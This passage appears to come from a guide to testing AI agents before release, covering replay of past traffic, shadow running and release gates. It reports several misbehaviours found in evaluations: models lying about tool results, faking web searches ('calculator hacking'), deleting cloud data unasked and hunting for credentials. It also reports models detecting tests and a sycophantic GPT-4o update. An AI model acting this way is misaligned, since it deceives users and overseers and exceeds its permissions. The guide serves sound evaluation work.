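Few companies have published measurements of feedback from live work into their AI systems. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a feedback loop at Airbnb, where a language model suggests replies to human support workers, the "agents" of the title. Forty workers annotated more than 5,000 real cases, at about 11 a day each. For each case, they recorded which of two suggestions they preferred, whether they used it and why, which help articles were relevant, and what information was missing.

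Airbnb used these records mainly to retrain its models, not to write regression tests, but the loop has the same early steps. Updating the models had taken three months when staff labelled data separately from live work, and the new process reduced this to weeks. The system's top 75 results included 70.8% of the relevant articles, up from 63.4%, and 41.0% of its top eight results were relevant, up from 35.7%. Workers also adopted its suggestions 4.5% more often.

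Only part of these gains came from collecting feedback during live work. Models retrained on the old kind of labels reached 67.0% and 39.4% on the same two measures, so about half of the first gain and most of the second would have come from retraining anyway. The test data also came from the new process, which may have favoured models trained on its data. The pilot was short and covered only English-language support.

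Reviewers agreed with workers' reports of missing information 76.5% of the time when workers recorded them during the case, compared with 63.9% when they recorded them afterwards. The delay made little difference for the other three kinds of feedback. An employee who takes over a refund should therefore write down immediately what information the agent lacked, such as the toaster's price, but can fill in the rest of the form later.

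### Do past failures make a good test set?

The main objection to testing agents on past failures is that engineers can keep adjusting the instructions until the agent passes every stored case without getting better at new ones. The stored cases also misrepresent how common each failure is, because they include only the failures the team happened to find.

The shop's 85 failures illustrate the second problem. If the team stored all of them as tests, a repair that fixed only the refunds that were too small would make 49 of them (58%) pass, but it would remove only about 35% of the wrong refunds in live use. Weighting each group by its estimated number of failures per week corrects this. The weighted score is still not a live failure rate, because the set excludes the 7,400 requests that version A closed correctly, some of which a new version might get wrong.

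Held-out cases help detect overfitting. The team could show the engineers eight of the 12 partial returns that the audit found and hold back the other four. If someone then adds the instruction "If a customer returns a toaster, refund $30," the agent may pass the toaster test but fail a held-out case in which a customer returns a lamp. Each time the team adjusts the agent in response to a poor result on the held-out cases, those cases become a little more like training cases and less useful for detecting overfitting, so the team eventually needs new ones.

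New cases have to come from live use, because weights and held-out cases cannot reveal a kind of failure that nobody has seen. *AI Evals* suggests reviewing at least 100 fresh traces every two to four weeks, and 10 to 20 unusual ones each week between those reviews. Descript, which makes video-editing software, builds its tests from real user projects. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) reports that the company gets results on quality, cost and errors within six hours of a model change, and that signs of user dissatisfaction now drive the process.

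Old cases still have some value. When Airbnb retrained its models on a mix of old and new records instead of new ones alone, precision rose by 8% on the old data and 4% on the recent data. Although this evidence comes from training, it suggests that older requests remain relevant to current ones.

The test set can't grow forever. *AI Evals* recommends retiring tests that every version passes, or running them less often, because they no longer help in choosing between versions. At Anthropic, a once-hard task with a high pass rate can instead "graduate" into the regression set, where nearly every test should pass and a failure is a warning. Zapier has experimented with a similar split between cases that protect existing uses and cases that are still too hard, such as completing 200 tool calls in a row.

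A team can decide which passing tests to keep by comparing what each test costs with what it is likely to save. Nine runs of the toaster test cost $3.60. If the agent started refunding whole orders again, it would make about 220 of these refunds a week, at an average cost of $25 each, or $5,500 in total. Even if that happened in only one release out of 100 and took a week to notice, the test would save an average of $55 per release. A test that takes an hour to run and needs an expert to grade it is harder to justify once every version passes, unless the failure would be very serious.

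Scores from before and after a change to the test set can't be compared directly. Suppose version A passes 45 of 50 tests, and the team then replaces 20 tests that every version passes with 20 recent failures. Version B passes 38 of the new 50, which looks like a fall from 90% to 76%. But if version A passes only 30 of the new 50, or 60%, version B is better by 16 points.

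## Replaying past traffic with a new version

Replaying past traffic can show whether a new version of the refund agent mishandles requests that version A got right, which the shop's 85 stored failures cannot show. The team takes a random sample of recent requests, keeps the record of each one up to a chosen point, lets the new version continue from there, and grades the result, without moving any money or showing customers the outcome.

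The shop already has some of the right answers, because employees worked out the correct refund for the 400 closures they audited and for every escalated request. A sample of 320 audited closures and 80 escalations has the same mix as a normal week. If version B performs as in the earlier table, it will close about 56 of these 400 requests wrongly, compared with about 24 for A. That is a difference of eight percentage points, give or take about four, and at $0.20 a run the replay costs $80. (The shop's figures are again invented.)

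But a random replay, like the random audits, will miss most rare failures, so stored tests are better for those. OpenAI found that when it improved a model on tests built from real incidents, the model also behaved more safely in live use. The shop should run the stored tests to check whether a known fault has returned, and use the random sample to estimate how often the new version will fail.

### Where to cut the record

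In the kettle refund, the agent asked whether the customer wanted store credit or a card refund. If the team keeps only the customer's first message, the new version has to do the whole job, but it may ask a question that the real customer never answered. A language model can play the customer, although its answers may be unrealistic.

If the team instead keeps everything up to the customer's reply, "card", the conversation stays real. But the new version then starts with the old version's lookups and any mistakes the old version had made, so the replay tests only the steps after that reply.

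### OpenAI's forecasts

The largest published test of replay comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, dated August 2025 to March 2026. They wanted to forecast how often a new model would misbehave once it was live. Their method has five steps:

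1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have a model grader check each response for every known kind of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on live conversations and compare the rates.

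The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden content, such as hate or help with violence, and deception, such as lying about what a tool had returned. They replayed only one response per conversation because simulating several turns had not noticeably improved the estimates in early experiments. Simulating several turns may be more useful for agents, whose early mistakes often lead to later ones.

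For GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, so the outcomes could not influence the forecasts. They filed a first set on March 6, 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the replay more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team inspected the live results. These final forecasts came too late to inform the release.

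#### What the forecasts got right

Across three releases, the rate of a type of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual test set, made up of hard prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, did so in seven.

Much of the gap between replay and the hard prompts comes from one category, extremism. It accounted for three of the hard prompts' six misses, because every model had a failure rate of zero on those prompts and the score could not show a change. Without extremism, replay was right in nine of ten cases and the hard prompts in seven. Over all 27 cases, including those with small changes, replay was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16. A team can't know before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so the full set is closer to what it would experience.

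Replay also estimates the rate. According to OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of either 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

The automatic search had one success, which was finding "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The researchers ran the replay after GPT-5.1's release, but the result shows that the behaviour would have been visible before users encountered it. It was the only new misbehaviour they knew of in the period, and it was fairly common, so this success is weak evidence of how likely the search is to find a rarer one.

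#### What they got wrong

The main registered prediction was that replay would forecast better than simply assuming each behaviour stays as common as it was with the previous model. Replay did not beat this baseline (*p* = 0.66). It scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The table shows some of the accurate and inaccurate forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses.

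| Behaviour | Previous model, live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, while the assumption of no change missed it entirely. But replay also predicted that made-up facts would fall by half, and they became more common. Under the scoring that Williams and colleagues had registered, this miss cancelled out the success on tools. Replay also predicted that calculator hacking would almost disappear, but it tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

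Replay was more accurate than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, but in only three of the nine that changed less. The no-change forecast uses the old model's live rate, which contains no simulation error, so it is hard to improve on when little has changed. But it can never predict a change, and the main reason to run a replay is to detect changes in advance.

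The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, measured on a logarithmic scale across three releases. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because some behaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay forecasts and about 0.87 when the previous model's rates are used as the forecast.

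In six of nine categories, replay beat rate estimates based on the hard prompts (*p* = 0.047). But the researchers corrected two errors in their inputs after seeing the outcomes, and they say this result should not count as confirmation.

Replaying past traffic is unlikely to catch very rare failures. OpenAI estimates that its replays cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

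### Unfaithful environments and changed traffic

A replay can misestimate the live rate because the test environment differs from the live one, or because users send the new version different requests. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by replaying GPT-5.4 on both its predecessor's live traffic and its own. Suppose a replay on the old traffic gives 10 cases per 100,000, a replay on the new traffic gives 12, and the live rate is 30. The change in traffic then accounts for a factor of 1.2 (12/10) and the environment for a factor of 2.5 (30/12), so the original estimate was too low by a factor of 3.

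The environment caused most of the large errors, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that their software for running the model differed from the software used in ChatGPT, and they have since fixed this.

Changes in traffic mattered less, but these releases came close together and the product changed little. If the refund shop let its agent handle warranty claims for the first time, last month's requests would contain nothing like them. Rates also varied while a single model was deployed, often by more than they changed between models, though updates to the models' instructions may explain part of that. The researchers concluded that the most recent traffic is probably the best to sample.

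A full split is possible only after a release, when the new version has its own traffic. Before then, a team can check the environment by replaying the current version on its own traffic and comparing the resulting rate with the known live rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report for a later release, describes such a check. The replayed rates were typically off by a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for deception and similar behaviour.

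OpenAI then compared the new model's replay with the old model's replay, rather than with the old model's live rate, so that distortions common to both replays would cancel. Suppose the shop's replay shows version A failing on 9% of requests, when its live rate is 6%, and shows version B failing on 21%. B fails 2.3 times as often as A in replay, which suggests a live rate of about 14% rather than 21%. This works only if the replay environment changes both versions' error rates by the same factor.

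According to the same report, OpenAI had changed the replay software so much since the previous release that it could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened. A team can avoid this by keeping the old graders and software until it has scored the forecasts made with them.

### Why agents are harder to replay

A chat model needs little more than the conversation to write its next response, but an agent also needs tools, whose results depend on files, databases and websites that have changed since the original run. A single coding run can involve hundreds of tool calls. The team could connect the new version to the live systems, but the test could then delete data or leak secrets, which is the kind of harm the team is trying to predict.

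Recorded replies help less the further the new version departs from the old one's path, so Williams and colleagues had a language model write the tool replies. They tested this on about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by the company's own employees. All came from the part of the traffic for which they had the complete state of the code. They gave the simulator four kinds of help:

| What the simulator received | How it helps | Where it falls short |
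|---|---|---|
| The original trace | The same call can get the same reply, including a temporary failure | The new version may make different calls |
| The code as it stood at the time | The simulator can run commands and return real results | It does not cover outside services |
| Past tool calls and replies from other runs | They show what a tool's reply normally looks like | They may not match the facts of this case |
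| Read-only access to outside services | The simulator can look up real information | The information may have changed since |

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model the shared beginning of a run and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulation had none of the four kinds of help, and 49.5% of the time when it had all four. Guessing would give 50%.

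#### Looking real and predicting outcomes

A simulated reply can look real and still be wrong. If the order tool's simulator prices the returned toaster at $35 instead of $30, the price looks plausible and the agent's $35 refund is reasonable, but the replay has tested a case that never happened. The simulator might also return "toaster received" every time, when the real warehouse system fails on one request in 50. Each reply would look real, but the replay would miss every error that follows a failed lookup.

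The score also depends on the judge. In OpenAI's reports on GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, a newer judge model mistook the simulation for the real run only 42% to 43% of the time. The simulations may have become less realistic, or the judge may have become better at spotting them.

Comparing rates gives better evidence. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding traffic, it misbehaved about as often as it had in the real runs. Before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, the replay predicted that serious overreach, such as deleting cloud data without asking, would be more common than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored employees' use of the new model. However, some of the replayed runs began with work by an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave the forecast an advantage that a team without such traffic would lack.

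OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to 54,218 coding tasks. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a 53% reduction. Because the counts are small, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Although the total fell, Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than its predecessor.

### Can models tell a replay from real use?

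A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than with users. OpenAI notes that this awareness has already affected the results of some safety evaluations. Replays should be harder to recognise as tests because they begin with real conversations.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each was real use or a test. It labelled 5.1% of the replays and 5.4% of the real conversations as tests, compared with between 98.9% and 100% of ordinary tests, which ranged from mathematics problems to staged chances to cheat. The model mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". A test built from a real customer's request need not have such signs, and OpenAI says many of its own tests based on live traffic avoid the problem.

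Later results from coding agents are less reassuring. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of its replayed runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. These figures count suspicions that the models wrote down unprompted, so they are not comparable with the 5% above, which came from asking directly. Astra may also voice such suspicions more often than the several models that produced the original runs. But a rate more than 12 times that of the original traffic suggests that something in the replays looked artificial to it.

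OpenAI repeated its comparison using only the tasks in which neither model had voiced a suspicion that it was being tested. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so written suspicions do not explain its better result. The check would not detect a model that suspected a test without writing it down.

### Replay with public conversations

Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's logs, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who agreed to share their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would be right in 50%.

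Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended this to five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between the public-data forecasts and live rates. GPT-5.1 even showed calculator hacking on the old conversations at a rate similar to its live one. But in the six categories most relevant to agents, which include lying about tools and claiming unfinished work as done, forecast errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. About two-thirds of the WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, so it contained little that resembles an agent's work.

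Outsiders usually cannot see a model's full reasoning either. In the main study, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for deception and similar behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found a much larger loss for one category, concealed uncertainty, since the final answer alone may show no sign that the model was unsure.

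Public chats are a poor substitute for the refund shop's own requests because they contain no orders or warehouse records and hardly any tool calls.

### Shadow running

In shadow running, the current and new versions receive the same live tasks at the same time, but the software does not carry out the new version's actions. When a customer writes to the refund shop, version A handles the request as usual. Version B gets the same message and can look up the same order, but when it tries to issue a refund, the software only records the amount.

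Shadowing avoids much of the work of rebuilding old records, because B reads the order as it stands today, and it tests B on current requests. At $0.20 a run, shadowing a whole week costs $2,000. Employees can focus on cases where the two versions' refunds differ, but they should also check a random sample of the cases where they agree, since both versions might make the same mistake, such as refunding $75 for the toaster.

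The shop has to hide A's changes from B, or let B finish first, so that B doesn't find A's refund in the ledger and decline to pay. It also has to find every tool that changes something, even those that seem harmless, such as an address check that sends the customer a confirmation email.

A shadow run becomes less realistic once the versions diverge. If B would ask for a photo of a damaged kettle but A asks for the order number, the customer answers A, and B needs a simulated customer or has to stop. B has the same problem after its first blocked action, such as a refund, because the later steps depend on that action having happened. Shadow running also cannot show whether customers served by B would have come back, complained or asked for a person. The shop can learn that only by letting B serve some of them.

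### Privacy limits on reusing traffic

A replay needs the text of real conversations, and customers may not expect a company to keep that text and run it through other models. OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations only from users who let it use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats and business accounts, removed identifying details automatically, and published only overall rates.

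These limits protect users, but they make the sample less representative. People who refuse to share their data may ask about more sensitive things. OpenAI's chat forecasts also provide little evidence about business customers, and conversations with attached files were missing for technical reasons. If customers with disputed refunds opted out more often than others, the shop's replay would make both versions look better than they are.

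Removing personal details can also mislead the grader. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports an apparent rise in made-up facts, which OpenAI thought might be partly a result of removing identifying details. For example, if software replaces a customer's name with an invented one in only some places, a grader may think the agent made the name up. The shop can check for this by grading a few conversations before and after cleaning, if its privacy rules allow an employee to see the originals.

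If the new version uses a model from a different supplier, a replay sends old conversations to a company the customers never dealt with, and shadow running sends it new ones. The shop needs to settle whether it may share the data before it starts a replay or a shadow run. It should also set a date for deleting the sample and record the results by type of request, so that it can still compare later versions with the overall rates after the conversations are deleted.

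## Offline release gates: what they catch and miss

Before version B of the refund agent can go live, someone has to decide whether its scores on the stored tests and the replay are good enough. With a release gate, the team makes most of that decision in advance by specifying which results will block a release. New versions are often worse than old ones. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Among respondents whose company had replaced the model in a live system within the past year, 45% said that either performance dropped and the company had to rework the application, or the company went back to the old model.

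### The rules of a gate

The refund shop's gate might look like this (all the shop's figures are again invented):

| Check | Rule | If the version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Refund goes to the card on the order, after an identity check | No failures in any run | Block, and nobody may override it |
| Stored regression tests | At most one failure in 20 runs of each test | An engineer reads the failed runs and decides |
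| Correct results on replayed requests | At most three points below the current version | Block, unless the head of support gives a written reason |
| Average cost per run | At most 20% above the current version | The team reviews the increase |
| Missing or unreadable results | Never count as passes | Repeat the test |

*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte et al., 2026) describes a similarly structured gate that an Italian consultancy uses for systems that answer questions from company documents. The gate returns promote, review, block or "not evaluable". A leak of personal data blocks the release even if someone has mistakenly set that check to "report only". Model graders can block a release only after people have validated them on the same kind of task. A comparison of two graders showed why this validation is needed. The cheaper one was barely better than chance at spotting unsupported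 answers, although its output was always well formed and its explanations were plausible.

A failure in the shop's regression tests triggers a review instead of automatically blocking the release, because a long list of tests will produce some failures by chance. A version that fails 2% of runs has a 94% chance of passing one test under the 20-run rule, but only a 29% chance of passing 20 such tests. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) instead counts a test as passed only if all of its three to five runs succeed. An agent that gets a task right 95% of the time would pass a five-run test 77% of the time. In *Building an internal agent*, the engineer lethain found that the signal was strong when all the tests passed or all failed, but most results fell in between.

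*Agentic Behavior Engineering* also requires separate results for each scenario, so that good scores on easy refunds cannot hide a decline on damaged parcels. It forbids dropping a failing test to get a version through. A gate has little value if the people who want the release can loosen it after seeing the results, so Zeloni and colleagues store every threshold in a versioned file, where any change leaves a record. The gate should also apply to changes other than a new model. In a course for developers, Anthropic recommends running the tests after any change to a coding agent's instructions, and reviewing any change that lowers the pass rate before merging it.

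Because no customer's money is at risk, the shop can also deliberately test for severe failures. Refunds to the wrong card might occur only eight times in 8,000 live closures, but the shop can invent 300 orders from customers with two cards and run version B on all of them for $60. If every refund goes to the right card, the failure rate on such orders is probably below 1%. The test does not measure how common such orders are.

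### Why small declines get through

Suppose the current version of an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks and a new one on 77%. The number of independent runs of each version needed to detect the fall is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the versions are equally good. The 0.84 gives the comparison 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. Here *n* = 7.85 × 0.337 / 0.0009, or about 2,900.

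| Fall from 80% to | Runs needed of each version |
|---|---|
| 60% | 80 |
| 70% | 290 |
| 75% | 1,090 |
| 77% | 2,900 |
| 79% | 25,600 |

A small test set will therefore usually catch a broken version but often miss one that is only slightly worse. With 100 runs of each version, the 77% version would score at least as well as the 80% version about one time in three. Even large public benchmarks have this problem. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such comparisons, notes that a two-point gap on a few thousand items is often small enough to be due to chance.

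With 100 runs each, a gate that blocks only statistically significant falls would catch this one about 7% of the time. A version that shows no significant fall can therefore still be worse. *AgentAssay* (2026) addresses this by adding a third verdict, "inconclusive". A version fails if the fall is both significant and larger than a chosen minimum. It passes only if the fall is not significant and the test was large enough to have found one. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the team has to run more tests or accept the uncertainty.

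#### Running both versions on the same tasks

The figure of 2,900 assumes that each version gets its own tasks, so one of them may draw easier tasks by luck. Giving both versions the same tasks removes this source of error. Suppose they each attempt the same 1,000:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 705 | 95 |
| Old version wrong | 65 | 135 |

The old version scores 80% and the new one 77%, but only the 160 tasks where their results differ help to compare them. If the versions were equally good, these tasks would split about 80 to 80, give or take 12. The actual split is 95 to 65 in the old version's favor, so the decline is probably real. This comparison is McNemar's test (1947), which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends for paired pass/fail results. If each version had been tested on separate tasks, the difference between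 the same two scores would not have been significant.

Pairing saves more runs when the versions disagree less often. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that pairing typically halves the variance of the difference. That would cut the 2,900 runs of each version to about 1,400. Two versions of one agent may be more alike than two different models, in which case the comparison would need even fewer. With one run of each version on its 400 replayed requests, the shop would reliably detect a fall of about 5.6 points. Its three-point margin is smaller, so the gate will often block a version that is no worse or pass one that is worse.

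#### Repeats and new tasks

A score varies by chance for two reasons. The test set may contain unusually easy or hard tasks, and the agent may succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next. Repeating the same tasks reduces only the second kind of variation.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example of comparing two models on 198 questions. The smallest difference the comparison can reliably detect is 13.2 percentage points with one run of each model per question, and 7.5 points with ten. By Miller's formula, more runs on the same questions could never lower this below 6.6 points. Running each model once on 1,980 different questions would take as many runs as ten per question on the original 198, and would lower it to 4.2 points.

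A run on a new task is therefore more useful than a repeat of an old one, but somebody has to write the new task and establish the right answer. Repeats require only more runs, and they can still help a good deal. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that a difference must be about 11 points to be significant if the comparison ignores that both systems attempted the same problems. Pairing the results by problem lowers this to eight points, and pairing with repeats lowers it to between two and four.

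Ten runs of one task, or ten versions of the toaster refund with different appliances, do not count as ten separate tasks, because an agent that gets one wrong will probably get the others wrong too. When Miller corrected for this on a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error tripled.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, Anthropic released three changes that made Claude Code worse for some users. Anthropic's April postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces the complaints to the product around the models, not the models themselves.

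The first change was to effort, the setting for how long the model reasons. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February with effort set to high by default, but the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. On March 4, the company lowered the default to medium, which in its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. The tests caught the decline but could not measure how much users would mind it. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, so the company raised the default again on April 7.

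The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning so that the model can see why it made each edit. On March 26, Anthropic began deleting old reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming faster. The deletion should have happened once per return, but it happened on every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Their usage limits also ran out faster, probably because each deletion caused the next request to miss the cache.

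This change passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in resumed sessions, which the company describes as a corner case, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause and released the fix on April 10. But in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post about the postmortem, Willison (2026) estimated spending more time in resumed sessions than in new ones, and had 11 of them open. One heavy user doesn't show how common the habit is, but a team can count resumed sessions in its traces before deciding how much to test them.

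Research on another coding agent suggests that changes of this kind deserve extra tests. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with the same model on 50 coding tasks. Changes to context management, the part of the harness that selects what the model sees, were among those most often associated with a drop in quality. The success rate did not improve significantly over the 35 releases, but later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. With only 50 tasks, the study could easily have missed small differences between neighbouring releases.

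The third change was an instruction to be brief. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic told it to use at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Anthropic found no decline in several weeks of internal testing and released the instruction with the new model on April 16, but the instruction hurt code quality. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

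Anthropic does not give the size of that evaluation. A team that runs many evaluations may see a small drop in one by chance, but a drop on two models makes chance a less likely explanation. The original tests could have missed the drop because they contained the wrong kinds of task or because they were too small. If 3% means three percentage points, a moderate-sized test set could easily miss it, as the arithmetic above shows.

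#### The live signals were slow too

Anthropic began looking into user reports in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Each change affected different users on different dates, so the complaints looked like a vague, general decline. Neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems at first. The lower effort setting lasted 34 days, the reasoning bug 15 days, and the brevity instruction four days.

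Traces may have shown the problem more clearly than the complaints did. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit of 6,852 session files, with 234,760 tool calls, by a user named Stella Laurenzo. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching the code first to editing it first. The postmortem does not confirm every claim in the audit, but a team could track how many files an agent reads before its first edit, without waiting for complaints.

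Anthropic has since promised that more staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code. For every change to the instructions, it will run a broad set of evaluations on each affected model and continue testing the effect of individual lines. It will also use a trial period and a gradual rollout for any change that might reduce intelligence in exchange for another benefit. These measures address the second and third faults more directly than the first, where the tests had found the decline and the company had to decide whether faster answers justified it.

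### The sycophantic update of April 2025

OpenAI had faced a harder judgement a year earlier, with a chat model rather than an agent. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

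OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence available before the launch. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests of deception and made-up facts mainly to track progress. The company weighed the testers' doubts against the good evaluation and A/B results and decided to launch.

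The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward, and OpenAI used the same kind of rating to judge its A/B tests. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a measure of approval, whether or not its answers are good for people. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI also found that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem together, which is a reason to test the finished version as well as its parts.

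Afterwards, OpenAI committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional early trial for some updates and more thorough release notes.

Giving testers more power over releases could hold back good versions, because experts may feel that something is slightly off about many versions that turn out to be fine. A team can't tell from one failure how often this happens, but it can find out by recording each tester's concerns before every release and checking later how often they were right.

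### How strict should a gate be?

A gate can make two mistakes. A false pass releases a worse version, and a false block holds back a better one. Let *p* be the chance that the new version is worse, *H* the harm if the team releases a worse version, and *D* the cost of delaying a better one. Holding the version makes sense when *p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *D*, or

*p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*)

Suppose a new version makes the right refund five percentage points more or less often than the old one. That affects 500 of the shop's 10,000 weekly requests, or $12,500 a week at $25 each. If a worse version runs for four weeks before anyone notices, *H* is $50,000. If a false block delays a better version by two weeks, *D* is $25,000. With these figures, the shop should hold any version with more than a one-in-three chance of being worse. If it could detect and undo a bad release within a week, *H* would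 fall to $12,500 and the threshold would rise to two in three. A gradual rollout therefore allows a looser gate, except for harms that the shop cannot undo.

Zeloni and colleagues simulated how often each mistake happens. Their baseline system passed 80% to 90% of tests, depending on the type, and the new version was five points worse, the same, or five points better. A simple rule released the new version if its score was no more than three points lower than the baseline's. Under its stricter setting, AGO estimated the chance that the new version was really more than three points worse, and held it for review or blocked it if that chance was 40% or higher. The last column below applies the simulated rates to the refund shop, assuming it considers six worse and 14 better versions a year and that a review always catches a worse one.

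| Tests | Rule | Worse version released | Unchanged version held | Better version held | Shop's yearly cost (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Simple | 41.8% | 40.3% | 23.3% | $207,000 |
| 20 | AGO | 33.0% | 48.6% | 28.5% | $199,000 |
| 100 | Simple | 38.4% | 23.4% | 2.3% | $123,000 |
| 100 | AGO | 29.9% | 30.0% | 4.1% | $104,000 |
| 200 | Simple | 29.3% | 17.9% | 0.2% | $89,000 |
| 200 | AGO | 22.2% | 23.8% | 0.6% | $69,000 |

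With either number of tests, AGO's rule releases fewer of the worse versions than the other rule does, but it also holds back more of the versions that aren't worse. Going from 100 tests to 200 reduces both kinds of mistake and, with these costs, saves the shop more than switching rules does. Even with 200 tests, AGO's rule releases more than a fifth of the worse versions. The simulation treats the two versions' results as independent, so a paired comparison on the same tasks should do better.

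Zeloni and colleagues argue for caution because a needless review takes some of a consultant's time, while a missed decline causes an incident in live use. By that reasoning, their threshold looks too high. They hold a version only when its chance of being worse reaches 40%, which makes sense if a false block does two-thirds as much harm as a false pass. An afternoon of review is rarely that harmful compared with a live incident.

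### Releasing on automated results alone

Some companies let automated tests approve certain changes without human review. In *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, Plumb (2026) reports that in August, 32% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents already allowed this for some low-risk agents or changes, and 24% were building towards it within a year. The combined 56% was down from 75% in July. Another 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July.

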